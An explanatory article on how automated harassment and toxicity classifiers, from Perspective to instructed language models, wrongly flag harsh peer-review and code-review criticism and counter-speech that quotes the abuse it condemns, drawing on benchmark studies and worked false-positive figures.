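# Harsh Scholarly Criticism and Counter-Speech Wrongly Flagged as Harassment by Automated Classifiers

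## What harassment classifiers measure and what counts as a false positive

Harassment classifiers are programs that score text for how likely it is to be abusive towards a person or group. The term covers models whose developers call their target "toxicity", "hate" or "harassment". Publishers and social platforms use the scores to hide comments, queue them for a moderator or give feedback to their writers. Some of the text these programs flag is legitimate speech. Harsh criticism and counter-speech are at particular risk because they can sound like abuse. Harsh criticism is a strongly negative judgement of a work, claim or method. Counter-speech responds to hateful, false or abusive speech in order to oppose it.

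Suppose that the moderator of a forum for researchers finds four messages in the queue, where X stands for an ethnic slur:

- "This paper is worthless. It has no control group, and the conclusion does not follow from the data."
- "The author is a moron."
- "Go home, X."
- "Someone just told her 'Go home, X'. Nobody here should put up with that."

The moderator should act on the insult and the slur, but not on the other two messages. The verdict on the paper is harsh, but it is about the work and gives reasons that the author can check. The reply repeats the slur only to condemn it, which philosophers call mentioning a word rather than using it. A program that looks for hostile words will find one in all four messages. To classify them correctly, it also has to identify whom or what the hostility targets and what the speaker is doing with the words. Developers often train these programs to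 predict labels that record neither.

### Harassment, hate speech, toxicity and incivility

No standard definition of online harassment exists, but *Agent-Based User-Adaptive Filtering for Categorized Harassing Communication* (2026) identifies two components that most definitions share: unwanted behaviour through electronic communication, and a violation of someone's dignity by creating a hostile, degrading or offensive environment. Many rules also include repetition. In England and Wales, the Protection from Harassment Act 1997 requires a "course of conduct", meaning at least two occasions when there is a single victim. Wikipedia's harassment policy describes a pattern of repeated offensive behaviour that a reasonable observer would take to target specific people. IFTAS's guide for moderators, *Online Harassment*, distinguishes harassment from legitimate criticism, disagreement and isolated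 rudeness. By these standards, "The author is a moron", posted once, is a personal attack (a statement that demeans the person instead of judging the work) but probably not yet harassment.

A classifier that reads one message at a time cannot tell whether behavior is repeated, so vendors define harassment by its language. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes the harassment category of the company's free moderation model as content that "expresses, incites, or promotes harassing language towards any target". A single message can meet this definition, which is circular because it uses "harassing" to define harassment. It also leaves unclear whether a paper can be a target.

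Hate speech is narrower than harassment in one respect, because it depends on group membership. *The Role of AI in Counterspeech* (Obermaier, Buerger and colleagues, 2026) defines it as communicative attacks on people because of their actual or perceived membership of a social group, and notes that it has no binding legal definition and is not always illegal. Under this definition, "Go home, X" is hate speech but "moron" is not. OpenAI draws a similar line, classifying hateful content about chess players as harassment because they are not a protected group.

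Much of the research uses the label "toxicity". In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) gave the common definition of a toxic comment as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment that is likely to make you leave a ...". They worked at Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary that launched Perspective API, a free toxicity-scoring service, in 2017. "Disrespectful" and "unreasonable" are judgements of tone, and "likely to make you leave" is a prediction of how a reader will react. The definition does not distinguish comments about a person from comments about a piece of work, so it could cover a comment that calls a researcher's paper worthless, which may well make her leave the discussion.

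Perspective was trained on labels that followed an even looser definition. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) note in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that the published definition of toxicity requires a comment to be both rude and likely to drive readers away, while the instructions to labellers accepted either one alone. Under those instructions, a courteous message could be labelled toxic if it seemed likely to drive someone away. The assumption that toxic comments drive people away is also doubtful. They cite an experiment in which removing toxic posts from social media feeds reduced the time people spent there.

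Incivility is a term from communication research. *Hybrid Moderation in Practice* (Barnoy, 2026) adopts a distinction between incivility, which is largely rude or harsh discourse, and intolerance, which targets people or groups in ways that violate moral respect and democratic pluralism. Heated speech can serve a democratic purpose, so a rule can prohibit intolerance without prohibiting rudeness.

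Researchers have often used one of these labels as a stand-in for another, sometimes with poor results. Hartmann and colleagues report a test of Perspective on tweets by members of the US Congress, which human coders had marked for political incivility. The best F1 score at any threshold was 0.33. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of the target that the classifier finds. The result matters for research on wrongly flagged speech because much of the evidence comes from Perspective. Hartmann and colleagues counted 241 papers that use or study it. The service closes on 31 December 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

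Counter-speech has competing definitions as well. *NLP for Counterspeech against Hate* (Bonaldi, Chung and colleagues, 2024) reports that the most common definition in language-technology research covers only non-aggressive replies that use evidence, arguments and alternative viewpoints. Obermaier and colleagues include any direct response to hate speech that seeks to undermine it, and their list of strategies ranges from appeals to empathy to plain insults. The broader definition suits the study of classifiers better, because classifiers process replies as people write them. Under this definition, a reply that insults or threatens the person it answers is still counter-speech, though hostile. A test set built on the narrow definition would leave out many of the replies that a classifier is most likely to flag.

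### From human labels to a flag

Building a classifier usually starts with people reading and labelling comments. For the model that Dixon and colleagues studied, human raters labelled each of 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles, as toxic or non-toxic. During training, a program adjusts a neural network's internal numbers until the output matches those labels as closely as possible. Developers keep some of the labelled comments for testing, because a model can fit its training data very well and still do poorly on new text.

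The trained model then gives each new message a score, usually between 0 and 1. Perspective returns several scores, and Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* lists insult, profanity, identity attack and threat alongside toxicity. OpenAI's *Moderation*, the developer guide to its own service, describes the score as the model's confidence that the content belongs in a category. Confidence is different from severity, so a mild insult in unmistakable words can outscore a veiled threat. Jigsaw normalised Perspective's scores on a collection that was half toxic, a proportion no ordinary forum has, so a score of 0.8 does not mean that eight in ten such comments are toxic.

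Next, somebody has to pick a threshold, the score above which the system flags a message. A lower threshold catches more abuse but also flags more legitimate speech. Researchers using Perspective have often chosen a figure such as 0.7, frequently without reporting it. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) warn in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* that the choice of threshold can drastically change the results of a bias test.

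The harm of a wrong flag depends on the last step, the action. Dixon and colleagues imagine a model that gives high scores to any comment containing the word "gay". If a website deletes every comment that scores above the threshold, people can no longer discuss certain subjects there. If it instead reviews all comments before publication, starting with high-scoring comments, they may appear sooner than others. OpenAI advises developers to treat its scores as signals for their own policy, not as an automatic decision to block.

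Newer classifiers use written instructions instead of labelled comments. A conventional classifier has to infer the policy it enforces from what the labelled examples have in common, as OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains. A language model can instead take the policy and the message as input and reason about whether the message violates the policy. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the task as estimating the probability that content violates a given policy, then applying a threshold. The classifier therefore still uses a score and a threshold, but a moderator can quickly rewrite the rule. However, OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform its instructed models, which also need more time and computing power.

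Prompt instructions can be as crude as a word list. *Context-Aware Detection and Victim-Centered Response Generation for Online Harassment in Private Messaging* (2025) reproduces prompts that tell the model that apparently harmful words targeting someone are "definitely online harassment" and that it should not overthink the tone. A model that followed these instructions would flag a victim who swears back at an abuser. However, a separate instruction tells the model to label a message as harassment only if it is absolutely sure.

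### How classifiers learn shortcuts from words

A classifier trained on examples learns whatever patterns separate toxic comments from the rest, including ones nobody intended. In the Wikipedia comments, Dixon and colleagues found the word "gay" in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of comments overall. About 9.6% of the comments in their test sample were toxic, so these figures imply that more than half of the comments containing "gay" were toxic. Treating the word as a sign of abuse therefore helps a classifier match the labels, and early versions of the model gave "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high toxicity score. The network could in principle have learned to use the surrounding words, but it had too few harmless examples for that to reduce its errors much.

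Swear words can also mislead classifiers. Bonaldi and colleagues list over-reliance on particular terms and swear words among the common errors of counter-speech classifiers. According to its documentation, Detoxify, a widely used open alternative to Perspective, scores profanity as toxic whatever the author's tone or intent. A model that relies on words it has learned can also miss abuse that uses words it hasn't. In one comparison that Hartmann and colleagues cite in their review of Perspective, an abusive word in Hindi scored 0.10 while the same insult in English scored 0.97.

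Commercial moderation services have the same problem. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent about five million queries to five services, including those of OpenAI, Amazon and Microsoft. The services frequently relied on group names, such as "black", to predict hate speech. They flagged too much counter-speech and too many slurs reclaimed by the groups they target, and they missed hate speech that avoided the words they relied on. Counter-speech is vulnerable to this because someone who objects to abuse of a group usually has to name the group, and often repeats the abuse. The audit dates from early 2025, so current models may behave differently.

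It is less certain why classifiers flag harsh criticism. Words like "worthless" and "nonsense" appear in both insults and ordinary complaints about films, software and arguments. Whether a model treats them as signs of abuse depends on the proportion of each use in its training data.

### Counting wrong flags

A false positive is a legitimate message that the classifier flags as abuse. Take an invented forum with 1,000 messages, 100 of them abusive.

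| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Legitimate | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

The false positive rate is the share of legitimate messages that the classifier flags, here 45 of 900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged messages that really are abusive, here 80 of 125, or 64%. A vendor could truthfully advertise that the system leaves 95% of legitimate messages alone, even though the same 45 mistakes make up more than a third of the moderators' queue. Precision falls as abuse gets rarer, even if the classifier stays the same.

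An overall false positive rate can hide large differences between kinds of speech. Suppose that the forum's 900 legitimate messages include 50 pieces of counter-speech, and that 40 of the 45 wrong flags are on those 50. The false positive rate is then 80% for counter-speech and about 0.6% for the other messages. A study of counter-speech or harsh criticism therefore has to measure the rate for that kind of speech separately.

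A classifier can avoid all false positives if it is allowed to miss abuse. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) compared how well moderation systems detected harms ranging from nudity to threats in 1,000 random posts from the social network Bluesky. Every flag by Bluesky's own system was correct, but it found only 12% of the posts that human annotators judged unsafe. Google's Gemini 3.5, with the full policy in its instructions, found 67%, but 45% of its flags were wrong.

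All these figures depend on someone having already sorted the messages into abusive and legitimate, which requires a rule. "The author is a moron", posted once, fits OpenAI's harassment category, so a flag on it is correct. Under a rule modelled on the 1997 Act, the same flag is a false positive. *Case as Judge* (2026) introduces a test set of 50,000 posts in which changing the policy changes the correct label of 10,000, though the text stays the same. Even a fixed rule can be interpreted differently. When Majumdar and colleagues gave two models the same Bluesky policy, Google's Gemma 4 labelled some posts "rude" that Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 labelled safe. In these cases, Gemma more often cited the definition of rudeness, while Qwen more often cited the exceptions.

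People differ at least as much in what they consider toxic. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues surveyed 17,280 participants and found that those who had experienced harassment were more likely to call a random comment toxic, as were young adults and LGBTQ+ people. If more labellers were recruited from these groups, some flags previously counted as errors would count as correct.

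Barnoy observed such differences in decisions about comments from a US publisher's website, all in categories such as personal attacks, hate speech and threats of violence. The 863 registered users in the study made 8,588 decisions and chose to let the comment appear in about two-thirds of them. A classifier that flagged every comment would be wrong about twice as often as it was right, judged against those decisions.

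## Harsh criticism of a work and attacks on its author

Peer review is a hard test of whether a classifier can tell criticism from abuse. Before a journal or conference accepts a paper, it asks other researchers, who are usually anonymous, to look for faults in it. Their reports contain many negative judgements, and a few also contain insults. Software developers review each other's code in much the same way, often in public.

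### Negativity, emotive wording and target

Classifiers tend to conflate how negative a statement is, how emotive its wording is, and whether it targets the work or the person. *Benchmark on Peer Review Toxic Detection* (Luo, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) treats three sentences as toxic even though they differ in these properties.

| Sentence | What it rejects | Wording | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
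| "I find this assumption absurd" | One assumption | Emotive | The work |
| "This paper has no significance" | The whole paper | Plain | The work |
| "They should find a different career" | The author's fitness for research | Plain | The person |

Only the last sentence is a personal attack, and it contains no hostile words. A program that looks for hostile words would miss it and flag "absurd", which describes an assumption. A program that measures negativity would have trouble telling the second sentence from the third.

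One way to tell whether a criticism targets a work or its author is to ask how the author could answer it. If a critic attacks an assumption, she can defend it or drop it, and if a critic doubts that the paper matters, she can explain why it does. But no experiment or argument would answer a critic who advises her to change careers.

A sentence's grammatical subject is a poor guide to whether it criticises a work or attacks its author. "The authors report no control group" has people as its subject but criticises the study. A comment can also mention the work while demeaning the people who did it, as when a reviewer quoted in *Quantifying professionalism in peer review* (Gerwing, Allen Gerwing and colleagues, 2020) called the authors "clearly new to this field" and added that it showed in the work.

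Accusations of misconduct are harder to classify as criticism of a work or an attack on its author. "You left out the results that contradict you" is about a person and could damage a career, but it concerns conduct that others can check. Gerwing and colleagues found accusations of questionable research practices in 30 of the 1,491 sets of reviewer comments they read. They attributed all of them to miscommunication or differences of opinion about methods. However, they read only reviews of papers that were eventually published, and a well-founded accusation might have prevented publication. Reviewers need to be able to raise such suspicions, so a rule against personal attacks must allow them to.

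### What counts as toxic in a peer review

Luo and colleagues took their sentences from OpenReview, a website where many computer science conferences publish their reviews. They found no agreed definition of a toxic review, so they wrote one from earlier research, an interview with a journal editor and conference guidelines. It has four categories:

- Emotive comments use sarcasm, rhetorical questions, exclamation marks, or words such as "obviously", "careless" and "just".
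- Comments that lack constructive feedback give the author nothing to work with, such as "The analysis is shallow" with no details.
- Personal attacks are about the author and not the work.
- Excessively negative comments dwell on flaws without acknowledging any merit.

A sentence counts as toxic if it meets any of these criteria, and it can meet several. The label therefore covers wording, target, negativity and usefulness, and someone who sees only the label cannot tell which of them led to it.

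Two of the categories would catch sentences that reviewers need. One example of excessive negativity is a statement that no revision could make the paper suitable for the journal. Recommending rejection is part of a reviewer's job, and this is a fairly polite way to do it. In the category for unconstructive feedback, Luo and colleagues say that "The paper is not well written and organized" becomes acceptable if the reviewer adds that examples will follow. But the test presents sentences one at a time, so neither the annotators' label nor a classifier's answer can reflect examples given two lines later.

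Grouping vague and rude criticism under one label also overstates how closely they are connected. Gerwing and colleagues read reviews from ecology and evolution and from behavioural medicine. Of the comment sets, 179 (12%) contained something unprofessional, 611 (41%) contained an incomplete, inaccurate or unsupported critique, and 850 contained neither. These totals imply that about 150 sets had both problems, so most rude reviews were also badly argued, but about three-quarters of the badly argued reviews were not rude.

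Even people found the four categories difficult to apply. Five undergraduates picked out potentially toxic sentences, and three senior researchers then judged 50 of them independently. Luo and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The three pairs scored 0.74, 0.52 and 0.34. The two researchers who agreed best then judged 300 more sentences, reaching 0.60 before they discussed their differences and 0.92 afterwards. One sentence they never settled said of a paper that "in its current state I don't believe this is appropriate". One annotator thought "I don't believe" was emotional, and the other saw nothing wrong with the sentence.

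Much of the discussion was about how to tell an assertive tone from an emotive one. One reviewer asked, "Would a superior method here not just be to take this brain information directly?" The criticism is the same without "just", so the word only adds scorn. Another reviewer complained that the authors "lack any clear discussion" of how their work was relevant. Removing "any" would weaken that complaint. The annotators turned this contrast into a rule that a word is assertive, not toxic, if removing it weakens the criticism and it belongs to none of the listed kinds of emotive language.

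The rule is practical because a moderator can apply it without knowing whether the criticism is correct. But its second condition removes much of the protection. Taking "absurd" out of "I find this assumption absurd" leaves no criticism, yet the sentence counts as toxic, presumably because "absurd" is a subjective adjective. The rule also doesn't distinguish a forceful attack on a method from one on a person.

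The final test set contains 313 sentences on which the annotators agreed, 131 toxic and 182 non-toxic. Only five of the 131 are personal attacks. Most were labelled toxic for lack of constructive feedback, the largest category, or for excessive negativity, the second largest. A high score on this test is therefore almost no evidence of whether a program can recognise an attack on an author.

### Opposite errors on the same sentences

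Perspective, Jigsaw's toxicity-scoring service, gave the 313 sentences an average score of 0.03 and a maximum of 0.32. Luo and colleagues mention a threshold of 0.4 from earlier work, and many researchers use 0.7. Perspective would have flagged none of the sentences at either threshold.

Luo and colleagues count this as a failure because, by their labels, Perspective missed all 131 toxic sentences. It did much better as a harassment classifier, since it did not flag 308 pieces of criticism and missed five personal attacks. The researchers suggest that toxic reviews rarely contain the open hostility found in toxic comments elsewhere. That would explain why Perspective flagged neither the criticism nor the personal attacks, since even an attack in formal prose has few of the words it learned to associate with abuse.

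The language models made the opposite error. Luo and colleagues first asked them in a one-line prompt whether a sentence from a peer review was toxic, without defining the term. They then tried the full definitions of all four categories, and finally a one-paragraph summary of them. They published only percentages, but the counts can be worked out. With the one-line prompt, GPT-4's accuracy was 46.33%, which is 145 correct answers out of 313. Those 145 must be 128 toxic sentences and 17 non-toxic ones, because no other split fits the published precision and F1 scores. GPT-4 must therefore have flagged the other 165 non-toxic sentences as toxic. The same method gives the rest of this table.

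| Instructions | Model | Non-toxic sentences flagged (of 182) | Toxic sentences missed (of 131) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One line | GPT-3.5 | 177 | 0 |
| One line | GPT-4 | 165 | 3 |
| One-paragraph summary | GPT-3.5 | 168 | 2 |
| One-paragraph summary | GPT-4 | 94 | 13 |
| Full definitions | GPT-3.5 | 93 | 24 |
| Full definitions | GPT-4 | 38 | 30 |

With the one-line prompt, GPT-4's false positive rate was 91% and GPT-3.5's was 97%. About 44% of GPT-4's flags were correct, compared with 42% if it had flagged every sentence. The models may have treated "toxic" as meaning little more than "negative". Giving GPT-4 the full definitions cut its false positive rate to 21%, but it then missed 23% of the toxic sentences instead of 2%. The definitions did not help the open models that Luo and colleagues tried, which stopped giving usable answers when the prompt became that long.

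These rates would not carry over to whole reviews. The undergraduates had preselected the sentences as potentially toxic, so most of the non-toxic ones were probably borderline, and a typical review sentence should be easier to classify. But Luo and colleagues left out sentences the annotators could not agree on, which made the test easier than real moderation.

The improvement also depends on accepting their definition. Suppose a publisher wanted to flag only the five personal attacks. GPT-4 with the full definitions flagged 139 sentences, so at least 134 of the flags would be wrong, or 44% of the 308 sentences that contain no personal attack. The model was instructed to flag vague and excessively negative sentences, so a publisher that copied the prompt into a harassment filter would get the same flags.

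Luo and colleagues also tested a simple sentiment model, which scores text as positive, neutral or negative. It agreed with the human labels slightly better than GPT-4 did with the one-line prompt, with a kappa of 0.12 against 0.06, but both figures are close to chance. Perspective reached a kappa of about 0.25 when Luo and colleagues lowered its threshold to between 0.006 and 0.06. Its scores therefore contained some information about which sentences people disliked, but only in a range too low for any moderator to look at.

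### Newer models and a system in use

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are now several generations old, and nobody seems to have published a rerun of these sentences on 2026 models. The nearest recent test is in *TADDLE*, where Duan and Li (2026) used language models to write 1,800 reviews of 50 papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. They instructed some of the models to review badly in specific ways. Eighteen experts then labelled the defects they found in the reviews.

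One of the six defects is "unprofessional and hostile", which covers condescension and belittling the paper. The reviews contain no personal attacks, so this label also concerns the work. It includes "out-of-scope suggestions" from an older list of reviewing faults, though asking for an irrelevant experiment is not hostile. When two annotators labelled the same 90 reviews, their kappa was 0.94 for hostility but only 0.64 for whether a review was deficient. People can apparently agree on whether a tone is hostile, at least when a model was instructed to write that way.

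Duan and Li gave four recent models one example of each defect and asked them to check 90 reviews, 62 of them sound. DeepSeek V3.2 wrongly flagged four sound reviews and missed 16 of the 28 deficient ones, while GLM 4.7 wrongly flagged 25 and missed six. Models given the same instructions can therefore differ widely in how many sound reviews they flag and how many deficient ones they miss. The flags could be for any defect, including factual errors, so these figures do not measure how often the models wrongly flag harsh criticism.

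The choice of labels matters as well. *Disparities in Peer Review Tone and the Role of Reviewer Anonymity* (Sahakyan and AlShebli, 2025) analysed more than 80,000 reviews from *Nature Communications* and *PLOS One*, using OpenAI's GPT-4o to label sentences as appreciative, constructive, questioning or critical. Researchers whose papers had been reviewed agreed with 91.1% of the labels, and impartial researchers agreed with 95.1%. A model can evidently identify criticism when "critical" is one of the available labels. In the test by Luo and colleagues, the only labels available for strong criticism were "toxic" and "not toxic". The comparison is imperfect because Sahakyan and AlShebli had no category for abuse and studied only accepted papers, whose reviews are likely to be milder.

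ICLR used such a system on a large scale in a randomised trial at its 2025 conference. The system, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5, sent reviewers automated advice on their reviews, covering 18,946 in all (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul et al., 2025, *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*). Its instructions included a checklist item for "personal attacks or inappropriate remarks", with three examples. Two are plain insults, including the remark that a paper's authors are "clearly not fit to be in research".

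In the third example, a technical objection, the reviewer wrote that an estimation method "will NEVER work well in high dimensions", explained why, and cited four papers that took another approach for that reason. The model answer includes advice to avoid absolute statements like "NEVER". The capitals are emotive, but removing the word would reverse the claim. Even a carefully written prompt thus included a forceful, well-supported criticism in the same category as insults.

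The error would have done little damage at ICLR, because only the reviewer and the conference's program chairs could see the advice, the reviewer was free to ignore it, and it was not used in decisions about papers. Thakkar and colleagues sorted the 69,836 pieces of advice into five groups, all about making comments clearer or more specific. They do not report how often the system flagged a remark as unprofessional, or how often it was wrong to do so.

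There is therefore little direct evidence that automated systems flag scholars for harsh criticism. None of these studies followed a researcher whose criticism a platform had hidden or punished, and none examined scholarly arguments on social media, where general-purpose classifiers are more common and a flag can have consequences. Perspective's low scores suggest that criticism in the formal style of a review would usually pass a conventional classifier, but a blunter post such as "This paper is garbage" might be flagged.

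### Code review

Code review is a useful comparison because developers also judge each other's work in writing, often more bluntly. *ToxiSpanSE* (2023), which describes a tool for finding the toxic words in a comment, lists the definitions researchers in this field use for several kinds of bad behaviour. A toxic comment contains insults, threats, personal attacks or profanity, so swearing at a bug counts. "Destructive criticism" is negative feedback that includes threats or blames a person's flaws for poor work. "Pushback" means a reviewer blocks a change because of unnecessary interpersonal conflict.

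The last definition depends on the reviewer's motive. A reviewer who blocks a change because it would break the program may write the same comment as one who blocks it out of dislike for the author.

*A Benchmark Study of the Contemporary Toxicity Detectors on Software Engineering Interactions* (2020) found that none of the general-purpose classifiers it tested performed well enough for practical use on developers' discussions. Their performance dropped more on formal code reviews than on informal chat. They failed on words that have a technical meaning, such as "killing" a process, and on comments in which developers called themselves or their own code "stupid" or "dumb".

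Training a classifier on the right kind of text seems to help. *The Landscape of Toxicity* (2025) reports that ToxiCR, a classifier built from 19,651 labelled code-review comments, reached an F1 score of 88.9% on toxic comments. That score does not show how many harsh but legitimate comments ToxiCR flagged.

Instructed language models look promising on civility too. In *Harnessing Large Language Models for Curated Code Reviews* (2025), Meta's Llama 3.1 agreed perfectly with human judges on whether each of 100 random comments was civil, but agreement on whether the comments were clear was lower, with a kappa of 0.64. Duan and Li's annotators also agreed more readily about hostility than about quality. However, a random sample of 100 may contain few uncivil comments, so perfect agreement is weak evidence about the difficult cases.

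Plans for new tools can still blur the distinction between criticizing a work and attacking its author. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) defines toxic comments as language that attacks the author of a change "rather than constructively critiquing the code". It then proposes an automated agent to "monitor and regulate the sentiment" of review comments and to step in when it detects toxic or aggressive language. Because sentiment measures negativity regardless of its target, such an agent could object to "This change will corrupt the database", a very negative comment that may be the most valuable one in the review.

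### Rewriting harsh sentences automatically

A program can offer a milder version of a harsh sentence instead of hiding it. Luo and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to rewrite 35 of their toxic sentences, ten from each of three categories and all five personal attacks. They told the model to keep the original critique and make it friendlier, with minimal changes. Human judges preferred the new version in 28 cases (80%).

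Some of the rewrites lost the criticism. One reviewer had called a paper's novelty "incremental", which in a review means the paper adds too little. GPT-3.5 kept the word but added that this was "a positive aspect of the study". The judges rejected that version because it changed the meaning. An editor who saw only the rewrite would have taken the criticism as a reason to accept the paper.

The judges also accepted other changes that lost some of the criticism's meaning. "I find this assumption absurd" became "I respectfully disagree with this assumption". The new version is more polite, but it turns a judgement that the assumption is untenable into an ordinary difference of opinion. A reviewer's statement that some notation was "wrong and confusing" became a suggestion that it "could benefit from clarification and correction". The author might still fix the notation, but an editor would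 be less able to tell how serious the error was. An 80% preference for the rewrites therefore does not mean that 80% of them preserved the criticism.

Rewriting also cannot add detail that a vague comment lacks. GPT-3.5 turned "Major baselines are missing" into a polite request for major baselines (existing methods against which a paper compares its own) but did not name any. Luo and colleagues concluded that a program should remind the reviewer to be more specific instead of rewriting this kind of sentence.

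In the ICLR trial, some reviewers received advice on their reviews but kept control of the wording, and the advice does not seem to have changed the severity of their verdicts. About 27% of the reviewers who received advice revised their reviews, compared with 9% of the control group. Two researchers compared 100 pairs of reviews without knowing which was which and preferred the revised version 89% of the time, though the pairs came from reviewers who had taken up most of the advice, so the figure reflects the advice at its best. Yet scores for the papers changed no more among reviewers selected to receive advice than among the others. Reviewers could explain an objection in more detail without withdrawing it.

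### The harm done by unprofessional reviews

There is a serious case for restricting harsh language in peer reviews. A forum user can mute a rude critic, but an author has to read the review and usually has to answer it, and the anonymous reviewer has influence over her career. Silbiger and Stubler (2019), in *Unprofessional peer reviews disproportionately harm underrepresented groups in STEM*, surveyed 1,106 STEM researchers and found that 642 (58%) had received at least one unprofessional review. Most of those had received several.

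Men and women, white or not, were about equally likely to have received an unprofessional peer review, but they reported different effects. White men had a 40% probability of saying that the experience had not made them doubt their scientific ability at all, compared with 20% for white women and white non-binary people. Women and non-binary people of colour were the most likely to report a serious delay to their careers. If these reports are accurate, tolerating rude reviews for the sake of frankness does more harm to people who already face other obstacles.

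The survey has limits. Silbiger and Stubler recruited through social media, mailing lists and organisations that promote diversity, and people who had received a bad review may have been more likely to respond. Respondents estimated the effects themselves. They gave their gender and race before describing their reviews, which may have influenced their answers.

Malički, Alsalti and colleagues, in *Unprofessional Comments in Peer Review Reports Across Scholarly Disciplines*, found much lower rates in a random sample of 1,147 confidential reports on 380 manuscripts. Thirteen reports contained an unprofessional comment. That is 1.1% of the reports and 3.4% of the manuscripts, compared with 12% of comment sets in the study by Gerwing and colleagues. The difference may reflect different standards as well as different samples.

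A low rate of unprofessional comments per manuscript is compatible with the survey, because most scientists could still receive one over a career. If every manuscript carried an independent 3.4% risk, a researcher who submitted 25 would have about a 58% chance of receiving at least one such comment.

None of this shows that harsh verdicts cause the harm. Silbiger and Stubler meant their definition of inappropriate reviews to exclude "frank, constructive and even harsh reviews". It covers comments about the author, cruel comments and comments based on personal opinion instead of evidence, but also comments that lack constructive criticism. The 58% therefore includes an unknown number of people whose reviews were only unhelpful. The 12% has a similar problem, because Gerwing and colleagues counted "the writing of this paper was atrocious" together with insults to authors.

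Rudeness and harassment also call for different rules. A journal can reasonably forbid sarcasm, and an editor can enforce the ban by asking for a new sentence, so the reviewer loses only the sarcasm. Calling a remark harassment accuses the person who made it, and most definitions require much more than one scornful remark about a paper, though repeated criticism of one person may qualify. If a single classifier labels violations of both rules as harassment, a reviewer who called an assumption absurd faces the same accusation as someone who set out to degrade a colleague.

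A civility rule need not reduce the amount of criticism. Sahakyan and AlShebli found that reviewers who signed their reviews were more appreciative and constructive than anonymous ones. Their tone was also slightly less critical, but that difference was not statistically significant. Reviewers at the journals studied choose whether to sign, so signing may not be the cause, but the result shows that reviewers can be kinder without criticising noticeably less.

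Editors may not need a classifier to deal with the worst cases. One researcher who shared reviews with Gerwing and colleagues had received nearly twice as many unprofessional comments as the next-highest participant. The excess came from clusters of comments on four manuscripts, where a reviewer who had been rude once was often rude again in later rounds. Without those clusters, the researcher's rate would have matched the average. An editor who asked the reviewer to revise the first rude report, keeping its technical objections, could have prevented many of the later ones.

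## Counter-speech that quotes the abuse it condemns

Someone who condemns abuse often has to quote it so that other readers know what she objects to, whereas a reviewer can usually condemn a paper in words that no classifier associates with abuse.

### Using words and mentioning them

A speaker uses words when she relies on their meaning to say something about the world, and mentions them when she talks about the words themselves. "Bananas have a peel" uses the word "bananas", while "'Bananas' has seven letters" mentions it. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) adopts a formal definition in which words in a sentence are a mention if they refer to a property of those same words. In counter-speech, the property is usually who said the words or what is wrong with saying them.

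| How the reply refers to the abuse | Abuse (use) | Reply (mention) |
|---|---|---|
| Quotes it | "Immigrants are scum." | "Statements like 'immigrants are scum' are deeply hurtful." |
| Paraphrases it | "Immigrants are disgusting." | "You have to stop calling immigrants disgusting." |
| Names a slur | "Go home, X." | "X is a slur. Do not call her that." |

A paraphrase fits the formal definition less neatly because it reports a claim, not necessarily in the exact words. Gligorić and colleagues still count it as a mention. The speaker attributes the claim to someone else rather than making it herself, which is what a moderator needs to know.

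All three replies keep the abusive words, so a group's name still appears beside "scum" or "disgusting", and the slur is unchanged. The words that signal disapproval do little to offset this, since many, such as "hurtful", are negative too. Punctuation is also an unreliable guide because people online often leave out quotation marks.

Gligorić and colleagues compared 1,826 hateful or false statements with replies to them. The longest run of words shared by a statement and its reply averaged 3.4 words. One reply repeated the four-word phrase "Jews are born greedy" to explain that the charge comes from medieval stereotypes.

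Platforms' written rules often permit such replies. In 2023, TikTok banned retaliatory harassment but made an exception for "non-harassing counter speech". In its guidelines for publishers, Facebook advised them on how to word counter-speech to avoid mislabelling, which suggests that it expected mistakes.

### HateCheck and Perspective

*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) was an early test of whether classifiers can recognise these replies. It consists of 29 functional tests, each a set of short, hand-written sentences that checks one ability. Eighteen contain forms of hate speech such as threats and slurs. The other 11 contain harmless sentences that resemble hate speech, which the researchers wrote by changing hateful sentences as little as possible.

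To decide which abilities to test, they reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 employees of 16 British, German and American organisations that work on online hate. Several interviewees worried that moderation systems misclassify counter-speech. One said that when people are "quoting someone, calling that person out", the system flags the quotation.

HateCheck therefore includes two tests of counter-speech, one with 173 sentences that quote the hate they condemn and another with 141 that refer to it directly, such as the reply about calling immigrants disgusting. Five trained annotators checked each sentence, and the researchers kept only those that at least four labelled as intended, so there is little dispute about the right answers.

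Perspective correctly classified 27 of the 173 replies that quote hate (15.6%) and 26 of the 141 that refer to it directly (18.4%). It wrongly flagged the other 261. Two research classifiers built on BERT, a Google language model, did somewhat better, getting between 27% and 33% right.

| Kind of sentence | Example | Perspective's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Dehumanising hate | "Immigrants are scum." | 98.6% |
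| Harmless swearing | (swearing at no one) | 98.0% |
| Neutral statement about a group | "I live with two immigrants." | 84.1% |
| Positive statement about a group | "I love immigrants." | 54.0% |
| Condemnation that quotes hate | "Statements like 'immigrants are scum' are deeply hurtful." | 15.6% |
| Negated hate | "No immigrant deserves to die." | 3.8% |

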